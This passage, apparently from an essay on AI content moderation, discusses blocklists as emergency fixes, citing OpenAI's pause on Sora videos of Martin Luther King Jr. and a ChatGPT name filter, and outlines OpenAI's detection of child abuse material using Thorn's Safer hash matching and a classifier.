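A blocklist can serve as an emergency fix because a name can be added while engineers are still debating the wording of a general rule. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures, according to the joint statement quoted by Graves (2025) in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*. In *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI*, Digital Watch expected individual requests to dominate early enforcement.

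Temporary entries can easily outlive the emergency, as ChatGPT's name filter did.

OpenAI uses both a list of known images and a classifier to detect child sexual abuse material. According to OpenAI, it compares uploaded images with known material using Safer, a tool from the organisation Thorn. It rejects and reports confirmed matches and bans the user's account. A match with an image that investigators have already identified is strong evidence, which matters when the consequences are so serious. A separate classifier looks for material that is not yet in the database.
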